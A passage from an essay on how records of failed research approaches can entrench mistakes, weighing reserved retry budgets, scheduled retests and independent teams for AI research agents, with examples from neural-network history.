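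The condition for reopening the field was also the wrong one. The 1986 experiments revived the field without any such theorem, so a funder who had waited for one would have rejected them. A better condition would have been a result that anyone could check, such as a layered network learning parity from examples, which was possible on a laboratory computer in 1970.

Most of the decline came before the book, so this is a weak test of whether careful wording helps. The 2020 result on obfuscated arguments in debate was also carefully worded, and several groups with staff and money took up the problem. Precise wording helps only if there are already people able to respond.

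### Reserved budgets, retests and separate teams

Reserving part of a budget for retrying recorded dead ends can expose mistaken entries. Suppose a team of agents makes 150 attempts at a problem and must spend 15 of them on recorded dead ends, one for each of 15 entries. One entry is wrong, and the approach it rules out would work in 30% of attempts. A single run has a 30% chance of exposing the mistake. If ten runs share the record and each reserves 15 attempts in the same way, the chance that at least one exposes it rises to 97%. A shared record spreads a mistake to every team that reads it, but it also lets the teams pool their corrections. If hopeless approaches succeed by luck 2% of the time, the other 14 entries would produce a lucky success in about one run in four, and a second attempt would expose most of these.

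This uses 10% of attempts, which is not trivial. In Ren's experiments, dividing the budget evenly between neighbouring and distant translations settled 10 conjectures, while shifting it towards the routes that passed their tests settled 13. Small protected shares with open competition for the rest, as in the full EULER system, look better than large fixed shares, though the difference of three conjectures may be partly due to chance.

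The calculation also assumes that retries fail independently, so it does not apply when they all share a flaw. Wang's agents gained nothing on average from trying the same tasks again. A scheduled retest therefore needs a change of conditions as well as a date. If computation grew as fast as it did for notable AI systems in the 2010s, a retest every two years would use sixteen times as much as the one before. For a result like the 2025 one on sparse autoencoders, a new design might be a better reason to retest than a date.

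Scheduled retests would have helped neural network research only if the reviewers had searched widely. A review in 1975 could have found backpropagation in Werbos's thesis if the reviewers had looked past its political subject. Given the computers of the time, reopening the field earlier would probably have produced better theory and more trained people before it produced useful machines.

Keeping some teams away from the record protects more directly against a mistaken entry, but those teams would also repeat the genuine failures. The Anthropic agents lost six points without their forum, which gives a rough and very uncertain estimate of how much this repetition would reduce performance. The separation is also incomplete with language models. Agents with neither the internet nor a survey still closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, presumably by drawing on what they had learned in training,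 which would include the field's conclusions about what does not work. A team built on a different company's model would be more independent, but probably not by much, since companies train on much of the same public text.

Requiring novelty is not a substitute for separate teams, because a filter like the one Chen and colleagues used favours ideas that the literature would not suggest, and would probably reject an old idea that deserved another try. Agents could instead write down their proposals before they open the record, then defend or withdraw each one that it rules out, which would take fewer resources than separate teams. Wang's agents already have to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each record, but they read the records first. Reversing the order would add a few pages of text per attempt, and would give the people in charge a list of the places where the agents' judgement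 and the record disagree, which is where a retest is most likely to be useful.
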